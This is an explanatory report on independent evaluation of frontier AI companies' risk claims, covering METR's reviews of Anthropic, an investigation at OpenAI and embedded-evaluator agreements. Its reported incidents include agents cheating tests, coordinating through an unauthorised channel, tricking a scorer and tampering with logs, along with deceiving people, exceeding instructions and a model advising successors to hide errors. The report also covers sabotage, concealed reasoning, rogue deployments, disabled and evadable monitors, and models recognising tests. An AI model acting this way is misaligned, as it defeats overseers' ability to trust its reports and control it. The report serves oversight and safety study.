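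When the article appeared on 14 September, eleven days after Astra's launch, the tiers were still missing.

### Evidence, interpretation and concessions

Outsiders built all six cases largely from material that the companies had released. xAI published the 71.9% score that its critics used, and OpenAI admitted in its system card that its monitoring was inadequate. A company that discloses less is harder to accuse, which gives every company a reason to disclose less. The evidence that might have settled the disputes stayed private, including Google's further tests of Deep Think and the expert judgements behind OpenAI's decision on autonomy.

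Watchdogs choose cases where something looks wrong, so these six cases don't show how often companies break their promises. The accusers also aren't neutral, since The Midas Project brought or pressed most of the complaints and Encode campaigns for the kind of law that OpenAI allegedly broke. Their readings still deserve attention because anyone can check them against the companies' documents, and because Mowshowitz, who credited OpenAI for its caution over the High rating, agreed with them about the clause.

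When a company and its outside critics disagree about what a promise means, the company's reading prevails by default. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model, leadership decides whether to release it, and the board can reverse that decision. Employees can report suspected violations internally, but outsiders have no way to appeal. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general can act afterwards, but any ruling would come too late to affect the release.

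No company admitted to breaking a promise in any of the six cases. Google eventually published the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro that critics had asked for, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking was below the limit that its coding model had exceeded. Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, but it would probably have done so with the new model anyway. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical without saying whether the July models had been Critical too, and it had offered to reword the disputed clause before the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. As far as the published accounts show, none of the companies withdrew or delayed a model because of these complaints.

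## Outside reviews of the companies' own risk claims

Google defended Deep Think with tests that its critics could not see, and OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex with the judgement of its own experts. A company can make such claims more credible by showing its evidence to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement and letting the evaluator publish a verdict. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three arguments from Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues at length that the risk from its models is at a stated level. METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions. Policy institutes want compliance reviews to address the separate question of whether Anthropic followed its own framework.

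### Testing without a formal role

METR's *Featured Research* lists the group's risk assessments back to March 2023, when it examined GPT-4 and Claude. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of GPT-4 but not the one it released, which could take in more text at once and solved some problems better. The testers also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), which might have brought out abilities that ordinary prompting missed. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that reliably judging the released model's riskier abilities would require testing that version and fine-tuning it.

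METR later objected to people calling this work an audit. It described the projects as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that the results would influence a release. If METR had found something alarming, the public would have depended on the company to disclose it and act on it.

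In 2024 critics complained that the leading companies hardly used outside evaluators. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called testing before release a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. The critics doubted this, arguing that once a company had set up the access system, sharing a model was as easy as clicking a button, and that the real obstacle was trusting an evaluator not to leak secrets or damage the company's reputation without good cause. Someone involved in arranging METR's access to Anthropic's models gave more mundane reasons: Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, which made it hard to keep a test model available, and both organisations kept changing their contacts.

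Others replied to this complaint by saying that there were too few suitable reviewers. METR's position gives this some support, since it prioritised the science of evaluation over doing evaluations and said that any expansion would depend partly on whether it could hire the right people. But METR also said that it had no formal arrangements with the companies and no commitments from them to provide access. An organisation has little reason to recruit reviewers for work that no company has promised to allow, so the companies were partly responsible for the shortage.

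### The pilot review

On 28 October 2025 Anthropic published its whole argument about sabotage risk, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who later defended dropping the pause commitment, was one of the report's four authors.

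The report covered sabotage, meaning a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, plant hidden flaws in the company's code or poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

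METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail. On 20 August Anthropic showed a small METR team a draft that included the passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team also received a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model.

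METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist like the one it had given OpenAI that summer. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each of METR's assumptions and briefly explain its answer. One assumption was that the company had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. If a company penalises a model for reasoning about deception, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out of the text while still acting on them, so reading the text gives less reassurance.

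Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nobody could have discovered the mistake by reading the public report, and Anthropic apparently hadn't known about it either. If METR hadn't asked for details, it would have based its review on the first answer.

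METR tried to compare the company's checklist answers with what employees knew. It asked to interview people who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR could contact these volunteers and other employees privately, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account didn't differ substantially from the company's. A single interview can expose a false statement if the employee happens to know the truth, but it provides little assurance about the rest of a long technical checklist.

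The redactions covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that the removed passages were commercially sensitive or could help people misuse the models. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Two redactions affected METR's assessment. They concerned how much more computation had gone into training Opus 4 than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described in the public report what it had shared on these points. METR could not verify the computing estimates.

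METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A draft of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of METR's objections, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues. The main remaining disagreement was about whether Opus 4 could hide its goals. METR thought that a model might learn to conceal a bad motive, or to recognise a test, without reasoning about it in words. It still considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

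### Opus 4.6 and two versions of a review

Anthropic gave METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic intended to redact, along with a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's description of the process mentions no staff interviews this time. Anthropic justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR pointed out that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that some of another passage could have been made public with little harm. None of the redacted material greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

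In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's overall claim that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the evidence. The first was that Opus 4.6 might have recognised that Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour were artificial and behaved better as a result. METR also listed bad behaviour that made it suspect there was more to find. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different infrastructure for the two models and looked for cheating in different ways.

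The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of how well the model could work alone. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have concealed dangerous goals during testing.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had problems nobody had caught.

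METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed that version too, and in its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) it removed two significant issues and six minor ones. Anthropic had settled the two significant issues by improving its written argument, in one case by addressing ways that bad goals could arise outside reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Both major objections remained, probably because answering them would have required new experiments and Anthropic had less than a week.

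METR (2026) published both versions on 12 March and recommended that readers use the first. This makes it harder for a company to submit a weak argument, adopt the reviewer's corrections and present the result as independently endorsed. It also lets readers see what Anthropic considered an adequate case before outsiders challenged it.

### Sixteen employees and one question

The May 2026 review was the most critical of the three. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that a model could take over scientific work and speed it up enough to contribute to a catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it understood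 that field best. It therefore considered the risk from automated research in any field to be very low.

Anthropic's models already scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

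METR obtained the survey questions and found that the lowest answer an employee could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Anthropic could therefore have presented the result in the same words even if all sixteen employees had put the chance at 40%. The survey needed a lower option to support a claim of very low risk, and METR suggested adding one for a chance below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

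Five of the sixteen had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some may well have misread the question, but Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had chosen the lowest answer by mistake had no similar chance to correct it. Karnofsky had described the pressure at Anthropic to find that models lacked dangerous abilities. METR saw no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on these five employees, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

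The survey's wording was also leading. Its title named ASL-4, a tier of Anthropic's policy, and its introduction told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that tier in or out. The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. Even if Anthropic had chosen the sixteen employees at random and all of them had sincerely given the lowest answer, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A bigger survey would narrow that range but would not help if employees in general are bad at judging what AI can do. METR suspected they are, because its own randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates.

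METR found two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning that even a perfect survey would not have closed. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity, although METR thought this was probably right. Second, research could speed up dramatically without full automation, which a survey about replacing a whole researcher would miss. Progress might become dangerously fast if models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while humans chose only the direction.

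The table summarises METR's verdict on the main steps in the argument.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the reasoning | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very near full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
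| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

METR doubted the second claim but agreed with the third because it had other evidence. Anthropic privately shared examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and further analysis of how employees used the model, which helped, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was substantially automating a risky field of science. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

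The absence of alarming reports is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it only became available after the release, so a company can't use the same argument to justify releasing its next model. METR had relied on similar evidence in March, when Opus 4.6 had been public for only weeks. The May review explicitly did not apply to Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's answer and the updated version

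METR's original review also raised a significant issue with how Anthropic had counted the answers. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. According to METR, Anthropic replied that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR still thought the published summary was inaccurate, and that it should have said that fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer.

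Anthropic's answer may be correct. But an employee who was thinking about a different threshold gives no evidence either way about whether Opus 4.6 had reached this one, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The difference between fifteen and sixteen hardly changes the risk. It matters more that only someone with access to the private correspondence could have noticed that the sentence in the public report was wrong.

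METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools, a word missing from the public report. It wrote an updated review that assumed these changes and dropped the two issues. Only the original review therefore criticises how Anthropic presented its evidence. Both reviews find the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion, because correcting the survey's description does not make the survey more informative. METR again told readers to rely on the original.

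Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this section, but this offers limited reassurance because the section relied heavily on unpublished evidence that Anthropic only summarised, including the survey itself. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

Anthropic also had a general veto over publication of both 2026 reviews and could request redactions, which METR would have been able to disclose. METR's 2025 review mentions no veto, only an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information. Anthropic made little use of its powers. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and made no confidentiality changes to the May review.

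Anthropic let a critical review appear, which suggests that it did not treat its veto as a way to approve conclusions. It also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Still, an evaluator that knows its work can be blocked may soften its criticism, and nobody can detect that from the published text. METR says it wants to limit companies to requesting redactions in future.

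### METR's own assessment of four companies

Eleven days after the May review, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, in which it made its own argument about risk instead of grading a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to unpublished evidence and to internal models, including their chains of thought. METR's posts about the project, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, set out the terms. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which of their unpublished evidence the public report disclosed, but they had no editorial control.

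METR studied the danger of "rogue deployments", in which a group of AI agents runs inside a company without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in use at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

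The conclusion about motive drew partly on incidents that companies had reported privately to METR. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR considers the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, and says its broad access let it leave out caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR also thinks periodic assessments of a company are much more promising than reviews of a single model at its release, because a model can do damage inside a company before the public uses it.

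These terms are better than a veto, because a company that disliked METR's conclusions could not remove them. But it could withhold the evidence that made them convincing. The main conclusions also cover four companies together, so readers can't use them to tell whether the danger was greater at Meta than at Anthropic.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, METR took on a different task, establishing what had happened, and published its findings on 26 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working together on OpenAI's premises.

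Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI dated the incident to 7–13 July. In that week about 1,200 agents, each supposedly working in a separate test environment, used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat throughout the cybersecurity test, ExploitGym. They then spent days working together on ways to trick the scoring program into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

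These findings make the incident look worse than it did in the first reports, which described two models looking for the answers to a test. Cheating by a single model is a familiar problem, but these agents had coordinated for days when they were supposed to be isolated, and some of their efforts might have destroyed evidence that investigators would need.

METR stated that OpenAI had redacted no information important to METR's conclusions except where noted in the report. Readers therefore know where important information has been removed. They have less protection against gaps caused by the limits OpenAI placed on the investigation. For example, any coordination between agents in June, or elsewhere after 13 July, would have fallen outside the agreed period.

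A month earlier, METR had described what a thorough investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then look for the cause, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, although a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI allowed only the narrower kind.

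One critic accused OpenAI of demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested a law to compel companies if they refused. METR's investigation still gave the public facts that OpenAI's critics could not obtain themselves. It is the only one of METR's listed risk assessments that investigates a single incident.

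### How much access METR had

METR describes its access as unprecedented, but that is a comparison with a low starting point. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, offer a more precise way to describe it. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what it learns about the model, and how long it has. They then define three levels, mainly by the first two:

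- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its chain of thought.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine all the model's internal workings and fine-tune it.

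Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and possibly AL3 for a model whose release depends on the results. They believe the levels match three standards of "appropriate" access, a term that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves vague.

The scheme was designed for tests of dangerous abilities, so it doesn't fit every kind of review, but it shows where METR's position has improved.

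| METR's work | Unpublished material | Time | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | 10 weeks | Checked for confidential information |
| Opus 4.6 review, March 2026 | Full report, internal review, answers to questions | 4 weeks | Redactions and a veto |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, signs of faster research | 9 weeks | Redactions and a veto |
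| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models with chains of thought, details of internal use, private incident reports | Covered February and March 2026 | Approved the use of unpublished evidence |
| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | Work on OpenAI's premises | 6 days on site | Redactions; OpenAI also set the period covered |

METR had black-box access to GPT-4 in 2023 and little information about it, which corresponds roughly to AL1. It had far more information for the Frontier Risk Report, perhaps enough for AL2. But prompting a model and reading its chain of thought still counts as black-box access under this scheme, even for a company's most powerful model. The information companies give METR has improved much more than its access to their models.

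Deeper access would help with METR's strongest objections to the Opus 4.6 report. METR complained that Anthropic had not used fine-tuning or similar methods to find out how well the model could conceal its reasoning. An evaluator with AL3 access could use these methods itself. Examining the model's internal workings might also reveal whether it recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues accept that such access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal a model, but think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces and supervised document rooms like those in other industries.

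METR also had more time than many evaluators, such as Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, which had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer reviews were probably easier to arrange because no release depended on them. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 were all in public use before METR's reviews appeared, so METR could correct Anthropic's reasoning but could not delay the models' release.

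### When the company selects the evidence

A reviewer in METR's position can determine whether a company's conclusion follows from the evidence it has provided. It can also compare the private evidence with the public summary, as METR did with the missing survey answer, and tell readers whether the redactions conceal anything important. The reviewer can do this without trusting the company's judgement, but it has to trust that the evidence is genuine and that the company has not left out anything more worrying.

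Suppose Heron's developer ran two trials with forty volunteers each. In the first, volunteers using Heron did only slightly better than those using a search engine. In the second, almost everyone using Heron succeeded. If the company shared only the first trial, a reviewer could find every flaw in it and still correctly conclude that it showed little danger.

METR's checklist partly addresses this problem. In one item, METR asks the company to confirm that it knows of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be. Heron's developer could confirm this only by making a false statement, which an employee who knew about the second trial could contradict. METR asked Anthropic to share its answers with its employees, which would make such a challenge possible. But the public can't see the answers, and METR acknowledged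 after the pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Independent evidence offers better protection. In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of METR's own tests and Opus 4.6's public record, neither of which Anthropic had selected. This worked because the model was already on the market. When only a company's employees can use a model, the company controls nearly all the evidence, including the reviewer's access.

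A company also chooses which of its claims to submit for review. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its verdict doesn't help readers worried about those weapons. Readers also learn little by comparing the published criticisms of Anthropic with the lack of criticism of a company that has invited no such review. Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's next risk report, published in August 2026, but had not done so when the report appeared. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of two sections of the August report, published in October and November.

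## Evaluators working inside the companies

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it depended on Anthropic to provide the evidence. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators look for evidence themselves. Staff from these embedded evaluators work inside the company, use its internal systems and talk to its employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the job as watching models develop during training, following decisions about how to build and deploy them, and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

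### Why testing a finished model is not enough

Until recently, evaluators often received a model shortly before its release, when training was over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, published on 29 September 2026, argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. During that time, a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so an evaluator waiting for the final version could not have caught the problem.

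Problems can also appear during training and leave little trace in the finished product. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions an example, reported by OpenAI itself, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

Apollo also argues that the danger depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alarm. A pilot at OpenAI supports this. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions.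 The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Someone who could only send prompts to the model would have been unlikely to find a flaw in the monitoring software.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it, as METR thought Opus 4.6 might have done. This is less of a problem with records of a model's ordinary work inside the company.

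Apollo was already taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face breach and the monitoring flaws are good evidence for its argument, regardless of who does the evaluations.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Altman's promise of "employee-like access", a phrase that critics later used against OpenAI.

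Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the Associated Press (2026) described it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

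Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant promise as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As summarised, the pledge is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor who reads documents for a week and never meets an employee.

The accord is the main public commitment in this area for Google, Meta and xAI. Google and Meta had taken part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but xAI had not. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by agreeing terms for evaluators to work inside their companies. Those terms took some time to negotiate.

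The main obstacle was publication. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Details of how a company trains its models may be valuable secrets and also the best evidence of how dangerous the models are. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

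### What the agreements allow

The most detailed public account of OpenAI's terms concerns Apollo Research. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the scope of the work, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms on disclosure. The Reuters report and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give Anthropic's main conditions.

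| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Systems seen | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, where relevant to the agreed questions |
| Freedom to choose questions | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
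| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Openness about redactions | METR can describe and dispute them | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
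| Use of what employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Approved staff only; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence before publishing |

Accounts differ on how Anthropic's terms treat customer data, privileged material and model architecture. Reuters describes them as off limits to METR, while UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, lists them as things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. METR could still use details of the architecture in its judgement if it were only barred from publishing them, but if it can't see them at all, it may miss any danger that depends on them.

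METR's terms are also the best that Anthropic offers. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access than METR but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can veto those of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier.

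SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is also at an early stage, with more limited rights than METR's.

OpenAI divided its work by subject. Apollo is studying subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

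METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

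When Apollo reports, the narrow questions should let readers see which of the four claims held up, which is harder with a broad verdict such as "risk is low". But an evaluator with a fixed list can't follow an unexpected lead very far, and OpenAI had to agree to everything on the list.

### When an employee says something damaging

The agreements differ most in what an evaluator can do with information shared in confidence. Suppose Heron's developer is using the model internally, and Heron has twice switched off its own monitoring. A manager left both incidents out of the records prepared for outsiders, and one of the manager's engineers tells an evaluator about this over lunch.

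Under terms like METR's at Anthropic, the evaluator can keep talking to the employee and then search the company's systems for traces of the incidents. If he finds them, he can publish, and the company can require him to remove only material in the agreed categories, such as customer data. He can tell readers about the removal and say whether he thinks it was justified. If he finds nothing, he has only her word and must decide how much weight to give it. Neither the Reuters report nor UA.News mentions any requirement for Anthropic to confirm what an employee has said.

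Under terms like Apollo's at OpenAI, the evaluator has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with the engineer, unless she is on the list of approved staff. If she is on the list, they can talk, but he can't publish what she told him unless the company formally confirms it or he establishes it independently. If the company declines to confirm it, he can report the refusal and explain how it limits his conclusions. Readers would learn that the company had refused to confirm something about Heron's behaviour, but not that the model had disabled its monitors.

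The confirmation rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember an incident or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour. But the company also learns from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked. If only a few approved employees knew about the incidents, managers could probably guess who it was, and an employee who foresees this may say nothing.

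Finding independent evidence may not be easy either. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of OpenAI's assessors has access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Any staff who noticed that Heron's monitors had stopped working would quite likely have discussed it there.

What the engineer discloses also matters. If she had instead revealed the second biology trial, in which almost everyone using Heron succeeded, her information would fall outside Apollo's four claims. At Anthropic, it would fall within SecureBio's field, but SecureBio would need permission to publish it. She would do better to tell METR.

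### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Von Arx says that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem really allowed to talk to employees. She points out that an ordinary employee doesn't need permission to speak to most colleagues. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

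Mowshowitz is pleased that the programme exists and considers all four organisations good choices, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge of 12 September and instead presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which is an easier promise to keep.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use an existing process to obtain statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable, although UA.News reports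 that it can withhold it because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

The critics are right that what OpenAI has delivered so far, though useful, falls short of Altman's pledge. Access limited to agreed models, periods and colleagues is not much like an employee's, even with the ability to request more. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, since Anthropic faced the same lack a month earlier and gave METR broader access. OpenAI's better defence is that it described these agreements as a first phase. If Apollo's successors can choose their own questions and talk to whomever they like, Altman will have kept his promise, though late.

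### The first results from deep access

On 5 November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which contains the most substantial findings so far from deep access to a company. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

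The project started before Amodei's pledge. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project was separate from the embedded evaluators. It is therefore a preview, carried out under older terms, of what such access can produce.

METR based its main estimate on an index that combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two. The interval gives a range of eighteen months to almost three years.

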